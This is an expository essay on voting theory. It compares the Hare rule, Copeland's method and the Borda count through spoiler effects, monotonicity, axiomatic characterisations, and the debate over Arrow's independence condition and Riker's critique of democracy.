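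### The order of elimination

Under the Hare rule, third candidates matter because they affect who is eliminated and when. Each elimination depends only on current first choices. A ballot that counts for z does not help the candidates ranked below z until z is eliminated, and by then some of them may already have been eliminated.

Removing the first candidate to drop out therefore changes nothing. If officials delete that candidate before the count, the first round begins with exactly the ballots that the second round would have had. The same is true of removing the first two candidates together, or the first three. But removing a candidate who survives longer and then loses can change the winner. In the earlier election with 100 voters, B drops out first, then C, then D, and A wins:

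| Candidate removed | First choices among the others | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B | A 47, D 27, C 26 | A |
| C | B 41, A 32, D 27 | B |
| D | B 47, A 32, C 21 | B |

C and D are both spoilers. With C in the race, 21 ballots that rank the candidates C, B, A, D count for C in the first round, and B is eliminated by one vote. Without C, those ballots count for B from the start, and B goes on to beat A by 68 to 32.

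Suppose there are three candidates, y is eliminated first, and w beats z in the last round. If z had not stood, the election would have been between w and y, so z is a spoiler exactly when a majority prefers y to w.

Spoilers affect the Hare rule differently from the Borda count. In Maskin's example with 45 and 55 voters, z decides the Borda result without being anyone's first choice. The Hare rule eliminates a candidate with no first choices at once, so y wins with 55 votes wherever voters rank z below first place. A spoiler under the Hare rule needs enough support to outlast a candidate who could have beaten the winner.

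### The squeezed centrist

A candidate whom most voters find acceptable may have few first choices. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, and each prefers the closest candidate. Left stands at 22, Centre at 50 and Right at 80. Centre is the closest candidate only for voters between 36 and 65, so Left has 36 percent of first choices, Right has 35 and Centre has 29.

Centre drops out, and Left beats Right by 51 to 49. Yet Centre would beat Left by 64 to 36 and Right by 65 to 35. All of Right's supporters prefer Centre to Left, but their ballots still count for Right when Centre is eliminated. Critics call this a *centre squeeze*. Moving both rivals towards the middle makes the squeeze worse, because Centre always gets the voters in half of the gap between them.

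The Hare rule does, however, offer some protection against extreme candidates. Lederer's *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation* cites a 2024 paper by Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg that demonstrates this effect. If voters are spread evenly along a political spectrum and at least one candidate is in the middle two-thirds, the winner will also be in that range.

This is because the last remaining candidate from that middle region cannot be eliminated. If there are rivals on both sides, the nearest rival on each side is more than two-thirds of the line from the other, so the candidate has more than a third of the first choices and cannot come last among three or more. If all the rivals are on one side, as when only one is left, the candidate has more than half. The rule therefore excludes candidates in the outer sixth at each end, but it may still choose Left at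 22 over Centre at 50.

This guarantee depends on where the voters are. If they cluster towards the ends, fewer of them lie in the gap where voters rank a centrist first. In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, Atkinson and Ganz model polarisation among both voters and candidates, and find that more polarisation is likely to make the rule's winners less representative. Moderates can reduce the problem by choosing their positions strategically, but they cannot eliminate it. *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) presents empirical evidence against reformers' hopes that the rule will reduce extremism and polarisation.

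### Losing by gaining support

The order of elimination also explains why the Hare rule is not monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 17 voters:

| Voters | Original ranking | Changed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |

On the original ballots, A and B have six first choices each and C has five. C drops out, all five of C's ballots go to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the two voters in the last row move A from second place to first, A has eight first choices, C has five and B has four, so B drops out instead. B's four ballots go to C, and C, which the two voters rank last, beats A by 9 to 8.

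A majority of 9 to 8 prefers C to A on both sets of ballots. A won originally because B kept C out of the last round. When two of B's supporters switched to A, B became too weak to keep C out, and A lost. Conversely, A loses on the changed ballots but would win if two of its supporters moved it down to second place.

Scoring the candidates differently in each round would not make the Hare rule monotonic. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, cite a 1973 theorem by Smith that no rule is monotonic if it repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest score. The theorem covers Baldwin's rule, which uses Borda scores.

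Woodall proves that no rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike, and rarely produces ties, can combine monotonicity with three properties that supporters of the Hare rule value: later-no-harm, later-no-help and the protection of a divided majority. Supporters can therefore defend the Hare rule's failure of monotonicity as necessary to keep those properties.

Woodall himself came to prefer a rule of his own, which he recommends in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* (1996). It protects a divided majority and satisfies five kinds of monotonicity that the Hare rule lacks, but it violates later-no-harm. In one of his examples, 11 voters rank A first and B second, 7 list only B, and 12 list only C. His rule elects B, but if the seven voters who listed only B add C as their second choice, they make B lose to C.

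### Conditions that single out the Hare rule

Freeman and colleagues prove that the Hare rule is the only one that treats voters and candidates alike and meets three main conditions, along with some mild ones:

- *Independence of bottom alternatives.* Removing the candidate who finishes last leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.
- *Consistency at the bottom.* If two separate electorates rank the same candidate last, that candidate also comes last when they vote together.
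- *Independence of clones.* Replacing a candidate with several clones, whom every voter ranks next to one another, does not change the result apart from the order of the clones.

When there are ties, their version of the rule returns every ranking that some way of breaking the ties would produce.

Independence of bottom alternatives and consistency at the bottom, with a continuity condition, allow only rules that eliminate the lowest scorer in each round. Adding independence of clones leaves the Hare rule and some odd rules that reward last places. The odd rules can produce a different ranking from the one every voter submits, so a mild form of unanimity excludes them and leaves only the Hare rule. If we instead replace independence of clones with the requirement to elect the Condorcet winner, only Baldwin's rule remains. So no rule that eliminates candidates by score can both satisfy independence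 of clones and always elect the Condorcet winner.

Consistency at the bottom is the mirror image of Young's condition, which applies to winners. An example by David Hill, which Woodall quotes, shows the difference:

| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 6 | 9 |

B wins each district by 7 to 6, after C drops out in the first and A in the second. But when the districts' ballots are combined, B drops out first and C beats A by 17 to 9. This violates Young's condition. It doesn't violate consistency at the bottom, because different candidates come last in the two districts. Woodall thinks voters would hardly ever notice, since officials don't normally count an election both ways, but he still finds the result worrying.

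Lederer sees no good reason to require consistency at the bottom, and offers another characterisation without it. This one keeps independence of bottom alternatives, equal treatment and continuity, but applies consistency to whole rankings. If two electorates each produce the same single ranking, the combined electorate must produce it too. (A similar condition covers some cases with ties.) Lederer also adds *minority protection*, which requires that, with m candidates, anyone who is the first choice of more than 1/m of the voters must not finish last. The Hare rule satisfies this because the candidate with the fewest first choices can have at most 1/m of them. Lederer proves that no other rule meets all these conditions.

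Minority protection is the condition that matters most in the election with 100 voters. It requires that candidate D not finish last among the four candidates, because D has 27 first choices, more than a quarter. D loses every pairwise contest, and the Borda count and Copeland's method both put D last. Someone who wants a ranking to reflect the views of sizeable minorities may accept the condition. But it also affects who wins, because protecting D in the first round means eliminating B, who would beat D by 73 to 27.

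### Core support

Supporters have two main replies to these criticisms. One is that the failures are uncommon. Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, say that the Hare rule and methods that elect the Condorcet winner typically choose the same candidate, and call the ballots in Alaska's 2022 special election exceptionally rare. But a centrist is squeezed out only when facing two strong rivals, so elections with only two strong candidates are weak evidence about how the rule performs in a close race between three.

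The other reply is that first-choice support deserves extra weight. Hyman and colleagues, two of whom work at FairVote, distinguish *core support* from the broad support that a Condorcet winner has. When they compare two candidates, they leave out voters who prefer a third candidate to both, if that third candidate finishes above the lower of the two in the Hare ranking. In the example with evenly spread voters, the Hare ranking is Left, Right, Centre. The comparison between Left and Centre leaves out Right's supporters, so Left wins by 36 to 29. The comparison between Left and Right includes Centre's supporters, because Centre finishes below both.

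They show that the Hare ranking is the only one in which every candidate beats all those ranked below by this measure. When the last-place candidate is compared with another, only ballots that rank one of the two first count. The last-place candidate must therefore have the fewest first choices, so the Hare rule eliminates that candidate first. The same argument then applies to the remaining candidates.

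On this view, independence is the wrong requirement because it gives every voter a say in every comparison. Hyman and colleagues argue from freedom of association that a party's members may choose their nominee without outsiders, so Right's supporters need not have a say between Left and Centre. The same principle explains why the Hare rule fails monotonicity. In the example with 17 voters, C's supporters help to choose between A and B only when C is the weakest candidate. If B becomes the weakest, B's supporters help to choose between A and C instead.

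The analogy with a party has limits. Outsiders can accept having no say over a party's nominee because they can vote against that person later, but an elected official governs everyone, including those whose preferences the comparison left out. The groups created by the order of elimination also need not match any real association. To defend the Alaska result, Hyman and colleagues group voters by party for one comparison and by their attitude to Trump for another. They acknowledge that such arguments need information about the electorate that ranked ballots do not provide. Officials have to choose a rule without knowing whether the groups it will create make political sense.

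Maskin objects that the Hare rule violates even his modified independence condition, for essentially the same reason as plurality rule. First choices for one candidate can take away support that another needs. In the Republican example, Kasich wins under the Hare rule with Rubio in the race as long as Rubio has fewer first choices than Kasich, but Trump wins if Kasich and Rubio swap their shares of first choices.

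One compromise is to find the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it by pairwise majority, and use the Hare rule only to choose among them. Kasich would then win in both cases, because he beats Trump and Rubio one on one. Woodall notes that this method still protects a divided majority, but doubts whether it is any better than the Hare rule alone. Like every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, the compromise violates later-no-harm.

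## The case for Copeland's method

Defenders of Copeland's method argue that the candidate whom more voters prefer should win a two-candidate election, and that adding a third candidate is no reason to reverse the majority's preference between the first two. They think a rule should override a majority only when majorities contradict one another, as they do in a cycle.

May's theorem supports the starting point, majority rule between two candidates. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, calls it a natural complement to Arrow's theorem because it shows what is possible with two candidates. Extending the argument to more candidates requires a further premise. Suppose a rule follows the majority when two candidates stand, and w is the Condorcet winner in a larger field. If the rule elects another candidate, x, then x would lose to w if all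 the other losers withdrew. So x wins only because those losers are on the ballot. The *Condorcet criterion*, which requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, prevents this.

No voting rule that follows the majority between two candidates can always prevent losing candidates from affecting who wins, but the proof relies on a majority cycle. Defenders of the Condorcet criterion see no reason to let losers affect the winner when there is no cycle among the top candidates.

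Llull's method of pairwise contests, from his *Ars electionis* of 1299, gave both candidates a full point for a tie, while the modern method gives each half a point. Arthur Copeland proposed the method again in a 1951 seminar paper at the University of Michigan. According to *A characterization of the Copeland solution* (Sanver and Selçuk, 2010), he offered no theorem to single it out. In 1968 Moon showed that Copeland's ranking agrees with that of a method Ernst Zermelo published for tournaments in 1929. Zermelo assigned players the strengths that made the observed results most probable.

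### When the majorities are consistent

If the pairwise results form a consistent ranking, with or without ties, Copeland's method reproduces it. To prove this, suppose candidate x ranks above candidate y. Any third candidate that y beats or ties with ranks below x, so x beats that candidate too. This means x earns at least as many points as y against third candidates. Since x also beats y, it has the higher score. If x and y are level, they have the same result against every third candidate, so their scores are equal.

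On single-peaked ballots with an odd number of voters, Copeland's method therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. The Borda count can overrule a majority even when the majorities are consistent, as in the election with 100 voters.

Under Copeland's method, a Condorcet winner stays in first place when candidates it beats enter or withdraw, even if there is a cycle lower down. Suppose w beats every rival head-to-head and some of them withdraw. The ballots still rank w and each remaining rival in the same order, so w is still the Condorcet winner and still wins. For the same reason, w still wins if a newcomer enters and loses to w.

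Under Copeland's method, the winner can therefore depend on a losing candidate's presence only when there is no Condorcet winner, which seems to be rare in public elections. Even when there is a Condorcet winner, the order of the lower places can depend on who else stands. Suppose three voters rank five candidates ABCDE, ACDEB and ADEBC. A wins whoever else stands. B beats C by two votes to one but loses to D and E, while C beats both, so C ranks above B. If D and E withdraw, B ranks above C. If A withdraws instead, the order of the others stays the same, because none of them earned points against A. Copeland's ranking can therefore serve as Arrow's contingency plan when a Condorcet winner drops out.

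Copeland's method also gives some protection against spoilers when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose candidate *a* would win if candidate *b* did not run, and a majority prefers *a* to *b*. When *b* enters, *a* gains a point and no other original candidate gains more than one, so *a* still leads the original field. If *b* does not win, *a* wins or shares first place. Holliday and Pacuit's *Split Cycle* (2020) calls this property *immunity to spoilers*.

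But b may win despite losing to a. Suppose five candidates, including a, each beat two of the others, so all five tie. A sixth candidate, b, then enters, loses to a and beats the other four. Now b has four wins and a has only three. Adding clones can also affect the result, because it changes how many wins other candidates can collect.

### Rubinstein's theorem

When there is no Condorcet winner, majority rule gives no clear instruction, and counting wins needs some other justification. Ariel Rubinstein provided one in 1980. He considered a tournament in which every pair of participants plays once and no match is a draw, and asked how to rank the participants from the results. Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge*, give his three conditions:

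- *Anonymity.* The ranking does not depend on the participants' names. (For candidates in an election, this is neutrality.)
- *Positive responsiveness.* If one of a participant's losses becomes a win, that participant moves ahead of everyone who was previously level.
- *Independence of irrelevant matches.* The order of two participants does not depend on matches in which neither of them plays.

Rubinstein proved that ranking participants by their number of wins is the only method that meets all three.

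An example with five candidates shows why equal numbers of wins must lead to a tie. Suppose A beats B and C but loses to D and E, while B beats D and E but loses to A and C. Both have two wins. The contests among C, D and E cannot affect the order of A and B, so we may suppose that C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. Place the candidates in a circle in the order A, C, B, D, E. Each one beats the next two around the circle. Only their names distinguish them, so all five must tie, including A and B.

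A similar circle works for any two candidates with equal wins, once we set aside the candidates they both beat or both lose to. Positive responsiveness then implies that a candidate with more wins ranks above one with fewer.

Arrow's condition is much stricter than Rubinstein's independence of irrelevant matches, which also lets a rule compare x and y by their contests with other candidates. With ten candidates, Arrow's condition excludes 44 of the 45 contests from the comparison of x and y, while Rubinstein's excludes only the 28 among the other eight candidates. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, finds it intuitive that the order of x and y may depend on how they perform against z, but not on how z performs against some fourth candidate.

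This condition alone does not favour Copeland's method over the Borda count. The gap between two candidates' Borda scores depends only on contests that involve at least one of them, so the Borda count also ranks the two without regard to contests between other candidates. Rubinstein's theorem leads to Copeland's method because his tournaments record who won each match but not the margin. Supporters of the Borda count can accept all three conditions and still object to discarding the margins.

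In 1985 Henriet extended the theorem to contests that can end in ties and gave three characterisations of Copeland's method as a way of choosing winners. Sanver and Selçuk note that all these results use the fact that reversing a cycle does not change the outcome. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each candidate has one win and one loss from those contests, and still does if all three results are reversed.

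Sanver and Selçuk justify the method in another way, by counting steps. A Condorcet winner beats every rival in one step. If x loses to y but beats some z who beats y, then x beats y in two steps. A Copeland winner never needs more than two when no contest is a tie. Otherwise some y would beat x and everyone whom x beats, and would have more wins than x. With W direct wins among m candidates, a Copeland winner needs

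W + 2(m − 1 − W) = 2(m − 1) − W

steps in total. Nobody with fewer wins can match this, since every rival they fail to beat directly takes at least two steps. Copeland's method therefore elects the candidates who beat all their rivals in the fewest steps.

### Ties and narrow wins

The main practical objection to Copeland's method is that it often fails to produce a single winner. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate has one win, so all three tie. With four candidates, no tied contests and no Condorcet winner, the six contests produce six wins and no candidate has more than two. If only one candidate had two wins, the total would be at most five, so at least two candidates must share the lead. With three or four candidates and no tied contests, Copeland's method therefore needs a tie-break unless there is a Condorcet winner.

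Adding voters does not solve the problem of ties under Copeland's method. With m candidates and no tied head-to-head contests, there are only m possible scores, and an extra ballot changes a candidate's score only if one of that candidate's contests is very close. *Split Cycle* points out that adding one voter cannot always break a tie.

Critics also object that a win by one vote counts as much as a landslide. Defenders can reply that two-candidate elections work this way too, since a candidate who wins by one vote still takes office. That is a good reply when there is a Condorcet winner, because every majority involving that candidate points to the same result. It is weaker in a cycle, where the rule has to overrule some majority and it seems natural to start with the narrowest. Suppose 100 voters submit these ballots:

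| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 48 | B, C, A |
| 32 | A, B, C |
| 17 | A, C, B |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose A beats B by 52 to 48, B beats C by 80 to 20, and C beats A by 51 to 49. Copeland's method gives a three-way tie. Holliday proposes electing the tied candidate with the smallest loss, which is A. Ranked Pairs also elects A, as does *minimax*, which chooses the candidate whose worst loss is smallest. *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries* (Foley 2021) instead proposes breaking ties by the total votes for and against each candidate, much as sports leagues use point difference. This elects B, who has 128 votes to A's 101 and C's 71. These totals are Borda scores, so the choice of tie-break raises the same disagreement as the Borda count itself.

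With more candidates, counting wins and measuring losses can produce different winners even before a tie-break. Suppose A has one loss, by six votes, and B has two, by four votes and two. Copeland's method favours A, who would be a Condorcet winner if one result were reversed. Minimax favours B, who would need five new supporters to become a Condorcet winner, while A would need seven. The drawback of minimax's attention to margins is that it can elect a candidate who loses every contest narrowly if all the others have a heavier defeat. Holliday suggests that voters may also find it easier to understand a rule that counts wins first.

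### Felsenthal's comparison

Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, compares 17 procedures on 14 kinds of undesirable result. These are some of the differences he lists between the three rules:

| Possible result | Borda | Hare | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner loses | Yes | Yes | No |
| A majority's first choice loses | Yes | No | No |
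| Rising on some ballots makes a winner lose | No | Yes | No |
| A candidate wins every district but loses overall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voters do better by staying at home | No | Yes | Yes |

In the full list, the Borda count has six faults, Copeland's method seven and the Hare rule nine. Felsenthal does not choose by these totals, because some faults imply others and some are much worse than others. He rejects any procedure that can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate, elect one whom a majority ranks last, or reject a majority's first choice. He also rejects procedures that are not monotonic. He considers these faults disqualifying however rarely they occur, so he rules out both the Borda count and the Hare rule.

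Felsenthal is more tolerant of faults that require a cycle, such as Copeland's failure across districts. If the same candidate is the Condorcet winner in every district, that candidate also beats each rival when the districts vote together. If the districts have different Condorcet winners, they do not agree on a winner. The failure can therefore happen only if at least one district has no Condorcet winner.

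Felsenthal requires a procedure to elect the Condorcet winner because he considers this the weakest extension of majority rule to more than two candidates. He thinks Copeland's method and *Kemeny's rule* are the best of the nine procedures that meet this requirement. Kemeny's rule considers every possible ranking of the candidates and chooses the one that agrees with the most pairwise preferences on the ballots. He finds the faults of the other seven more serious. Minimax, for instance, can elect a candidate who would lose to every other candidate head-to-head.

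Copeland's method is easier to explain than Kemeny's rule and, with many candidates, easier to compute. With ten candidates, Copeland's method uses the results of 45 pairwise contests, while Kemeny's rule selects from 3,628,800 possible rankings. Kemeny's rule produces fewer ties when there are few candidates, and Felsenthal thinks it is probably less vulnerable to insincere voting. If he had to choose, he would choose Kemeny's rule, because most elections for a single post have few candidates.

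Felsenthal rejects the Borda count because a majority's first choice can lose under it. The Borda count has none of the other faults he considers disqualifying, so his argument would not persuade anyone who thinks it acceptable for a slight majority preference to lose to a strong minority one.

### Whether the Condorcet winner must win

Saari rejects the Condorcet criterion. In the election with 81 voters, he favours B over the Condorcet winner, A. The philosopher Mathias Risse defended majority decision-making against him in a series of papers. In *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003), Risse argues that majority decision-making is coherent even with more than two options. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005), he argues that Saari's case gives supporters of Condorcet no reason to change their minds. Risse defends Kemeny's rule rather than Copeland's method,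 but both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one.

Risse objects that the ballots of a majority cycle, which Saari cancels, are balanced in the places they give candidates but not in their comparisons of pairs. He suggests instead that we may remove a group of ballots if, for every two candidates, as many voters in the group prefer the first as prefer the second. Removing such a group leaves every pairwise margin unchanged, so it does not affect the result under the Borda count, Kemeny's rule or Copeland's method. Cancelling cycles requires a stronger assumption, and Risse argues that Saari gives supporters of pairwise voting no good reason to accept it.

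Saari also complains that, under Kemeny's rule, one extra ballot among 17,001 can move a candidate from first place to last. Risse replies that any majority decision can depend on one vote. He thinks critics are too quick to reject a rule because of one surprising result, without asking whether the arguments for the rule explain or outweigh it. He accepts the same reply from defenders of the Borda count when critics complain that adding a candidate can change the order of the others.

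Saari also objects that Kemeny's rule would work even if individual voters had cyclical preferences, so it makes no use of the consistency of their rankings. The Borda count can also handle such voters, since it can be computed from pairwise votes, but Saari (2006) points out in *Which is better* that it cancels their cycles and leaves a tie. Under pairwise majority, by contrast, a voter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A still adds a vote to A's total against B.

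Risse traces part of the disagreement to a difference in aims. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each voter judges any two candidates correctly with the same probability, above one half. Kemeny's rule then finds the ranking most likely to be correct. But if the probability is only slightly above one half, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be the best. The Borda result is awkward for anyone who defends the Condorcet criterion as a way of finding the best candidate, because the model is based on Condorcet's own ideas.

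Risse concludes that both approaches are reasonable and that neither side can refute the other. He finds support in an argument by Steven Brams and Remzi Sanver about approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Brams and Sanver show that approval voting can produce the winners of almost any other system if voters choose suitable sincere ballots, and they think all these outcomes should count as acceptable. Saari objects that the acceptable outcomes may then include a candidate who loses to every rival, which leaves the word "reasonable" with little meaning.

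The argument from withdrawals for the Condorcet criterion is also inconclusive. In the election with 81 voters, B wins the Borda count only because C is running. If C, who loses heavily to both A and B, withdrew, A would win. Supporters of the Condorcet criterion take this as proof that B should not win, but supporters of the Borda count can reply, as Maskin does, that C's places on the ballots are evidence about A and B.

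## The case against giving up independence

Supporters of the Borda count, the Hare rule and Copeland's method all start by giving up independence. Some theorists refuse because they think the condition is right. The political scientist William Riker objected that no rule compatible with Arrow's theorem can express the will of the people, so a rule that gives up independence picks a winner without a popular mandate. Others would avoid the choice by having voters grade the candidates, because grades carry information that rankings leave out.

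### Observable preferences and irrelevant candidates

In the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow gave a reason for independence that does not rely on the dead candidate. He wanted judgements about what is best for society to rest on observable behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his argument that we could ideally observe people's preferences among the available options, but would have "no way to observe preferences among alternatives not feasible for society". A rule that relied on those preferences would need information that nobody can collect.

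Bengt Hansson objected in 1973 that this argument supports only part of the independence condition. It gives a reason to ignore unavailable options, but independence also forbids a rule from using voters' opinions of z to compare x with y when all three are available.

Gerry Mackie, a political scientist who defends the Borda count, argued in 2003 that supporters of independence use "irrelevant" in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the 2000 US presidential election between George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader. The group's ranking of Gore and Bush should not depend on how voters compare either with Abraham Lincoln, who was not on the ballot. Independence also requires that this ranking not depend on voters' opinions of Nader, even though he was on the ballot and opinions of him were as observable as opinions of Gore.

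Mackie's reply defeats the argument from observability, but a supporter of independence can have other reasons for ignoring Nader. Most of Nader's voters probably preferred Gore to Bush, so Nader is a standard example of a spoiler. Preventing spoilers is a better argument for independence than observability, but it justifies the full condition only if no weaker condition would prevent spoilers.

Arrow also wanted to keep comparisons of strength of preference out of the count. Mackie's *Is democracy meaningless* (2003) points out that using rankings already excludes direct measurements of strength. Independence goes further by restricting how a rule may use the rankings, because Arrow also wanted to exclude indirect comparisons of people's utility, such as those that rely on other options. Anyone who shares his doubts about comparing people's utilities has a reason to reject Maskin's argument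 that a third candidate's place on a ballot is evidence of strength of preference.

However, people's opinions of other options can matter for reasons besides showing how strong their preferences are. The economist Marc Fleurbaey imagines that Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Society must decide whether to move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Ann wants the transfer and Bob opposes it, whichever fruit each prefers. Suppose we prefer distributions in which neither person would rather have the other's basket. To apply this test, we need to know how Ann and Bob would feel about swapping baskets, even if nobody proposes a swap. Depending on their tastes, the original distribution may pass and the new one fail, or the reverse. Independence requires the same decision in both cases, because Ann's and Bob's preferences about the transfer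 itself are the same.

### One voter's change of mind

Patty and Penn (2015), in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, restate independence in a more appealing way. A change in one voter's opinion of z should not, by itself, affect how the group decides between x and y. Holliday and Pacuit discuss a precise version, called *unilateral flip independence*, which Patty and Penn proved equivalent to Arrow's condition. Under this condition, if one voter swaps two neighbouring candidates on a ballot, the group's ranking may change only for those two.

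With strict rankings, independence is equivalent to the condition that swapping two neighbours in a voter's ranking can change the group's ranking of only that pair. To show that this condition implies independence, suppose every voter ranks x and y in the same order in two profiles. We can turn the first profile into the second by swapping neighbours one pair at a time, without ever swapping x with y, so the group's ranking of x and y stays the same. Conversely, each swap leaves the voter's order of every other pair unchanged, so independence implies that the group's ranking of those pairs is unchanged too.

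The Borda count breaks this version too. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates x, y, z and another ranks them y, z, x:

| Ballots | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z and y, z, x | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| x, z, y and y, z, x | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x, z, y and y, x, z | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first voter swaps y and z in their ranking, which ties y with x. The second voter then swaps z and x, which puts x ahead. Neither voter has changed which of x and y they prefer. Patty and Penn add that when a rule violates independence, a voter may be able to gain by misreporting their opinion of z.

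Holliday and Pacuit reply that a single swap can create a majority cycle, in which a lead that previously put one candidate above another may no longer be enough. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B, so that the majorities put A first and B second. If the second voter swaps A with C, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A ranking that treats the candidates alike must then declare a tie, but unilateral flip independence would require A to stay above B.

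A supporter of independence could instead let only the order of A and C change, as pairwise majority does, and accept the cycle. This position is consistent, but it leaves an election official without a winner. The restatement therefore clarifies what is lost by giving up independence, but doesn't show that this loss is greater than the loss of a consistent ranking.

Patty and Penn's *Social Choice Defended* (2014) argues that Arrow's conditions are desirable and apply to many real settings. Their 2019 article defends independence, but according to Holliday and Pacuit, they find it compelling for decisions that weigh several criteria, not for elections. For instance, an engineer comparing two bridges on cost, safety and appearance might see no reason to reverse the comparison after reassessing the appearance of a third.

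### A vote on drinks

Mackie argues that violating independence can produce a better decision. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended*, discusses his example of a reception that will serve only one drink. Five guests come from a business school. The other four come from either a law school or a theology school:

| Place | Business | Law | Theology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beer | Coffee | Coffee |
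| 2 | Coffee | Beer | Water |
| 3 | Water | Water | Tea |
| 4 | Tea | Tea | Milk |
| 5 | Milk | Milk | Pop |
| 6 | Pop | Pop | Beer |

Beer beats coffee by five votes to four whether the lawyers or the theologians attend, so independence requires the two drinks to be ranked in the same order both times. The Borda count chooses beer for the lawyers, by 41 points to 40, and coffee for the theologians, by 40 to 25. Coffee seems the better choice for the theologians because they do not drink alcohol.

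Dowding replies by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks all four just below beer, and the theologians put them at the bottom, below beer. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 to 56, although the theologians still have nothing they can drink. The number of places between two drinks depends on the length of the list as well as on how strongly people feel. Dowding would protect the theologians by giving them special rights instead of relying on a voting rule to reflect how urgent their objection is.

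This is a strong objection to the Borda count, but it does not justify independence. Pairwise majority chooses beer with either list, so the theologians' objection never affects the result. The two changes also test different conditions. Replacing lawyers with theologians changes the rankings but not the drinks, as in Arrow's condition. Lengthening the list tests the version of independence that concerns removing options.

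Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, cites experiments by Davies and colleagues in which almost all participants rejected independence in concrete cases. These results undermine the claim that independence is obvious, though it could still be right even if it is unintuitive.

Saari's complaint that Kemeny's rule makes no use of the consistency of voters' rankings also applies to independence itself. *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* traces Arrow's result and a theorem of Sen's to a common cause. With the ballots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The same margins would result if two people each preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and a third had the opposite cycle. A rule that treats voters alike and looks only at separate pairs must give both groups the same result, so on this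 view it is unsurprising that the result can be inconsistent.

### Riker and the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that we cannot treat election results as the will of the people. The earlier election with 100 voters shows why his argument is hard to dismiss. The three rules elect three different candidates from the same ballots, and the Borda winner would lose a recount to C if the other two candidates withdrew. If the winner changes while every voter's opinion stays the same, it is unclear why we should call any of these results the people's choice.

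Riker called such results "arbitrary". Dowding explains that Riker meant they need not reflect the true structure of voters' preferences, because the counting method helps to determine them. He did not mean that they are random or unpredictable. We also have no neutral way to check which method represents voters' preferences correctly, since any check would require another method of combining them.

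Arrow's theorem creates a dilemma for voting rules. If a rule allows majority cycles, it has no stable result. If it prevents them by using other information on the ballots, its result depends on which information it uses and how. A rule that gives up independence can name a winner, but Riker denied that this winner has a special claim to represent the public.

A community could answer by defining "the will of the people" as the result under the rule it has agreed on. Riker replied that voters may misrepresent their preferences, so officials cannot know whether sincere votes would have produced the same winner.

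Riker still supported elections, because they allow voters to remove bad rulers. Dowding calls this a liberal defence of democracy, in contrast to the populist one that Riker attacked. Mackie objects that if results are arbitrary, politicians have little reason to please the voters. Dowding answers that politicians have enough reason to behave well if doing so improves their chance of staying in office.

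But the choice of rule also affects whether politicians are removed. Suppose A is the incumbent in the election with 100 voters. The Hare rule keeps A in office, although 68 voters prefer B to A and 53 prefer C to A. Even a modest defence of elections therefore needs some account of which voting rules are better.

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie sets out to refute the view that democracy is "chaotic, arbitrary, meaningless, and impossible". His case, which he summarises in the 2009 paper, is largely empirical. He argues that cycles are absent or trivial among large electorates, and that common voting rules tend to agree when applied to real preferences. He also finds a logical mistake in Riker's argument about manipulation. Even if manipulation could go undetected in any one election, it does not follow that it could go undetected in all of them.

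If different rules usually agree, most results do not depend on which one is used, which greatly narrows Riker's conclusion. This argument is less useful in a close election where the rules disagree, because that is when the losers are most likely to question the result.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles help to keep democracies stable, because losers have more reason to accept defeat if another majority could later reverse the decision. Mackie replies that if cycles allow any minority to win, they also allow extreme results that most people oppose. He adds that if cycles occur only among moderate options, they offer extreme minorities little hope.

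A narrower answer to Riker is that a procedure can be fair without revealing a preference the group already has. In a three-way majority cycle, the group may have no such preference but still has to decide. Its procedure can be fair if it gives every voter the same influence, responds to their votes and was in place before anyone knew whom it would favour. Losers then have a reason to accept the result, even if another fair procedure would have chosen someone else.

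Patty and Penn also hold that one can take Arrow's theorem seriously without calling democracy meaningless. They see the difficulty of reconciling competing goals as the logical foundation of democratic government. *Legitimacy and Choice* (2014) concludes that democratic procedures "really matter".

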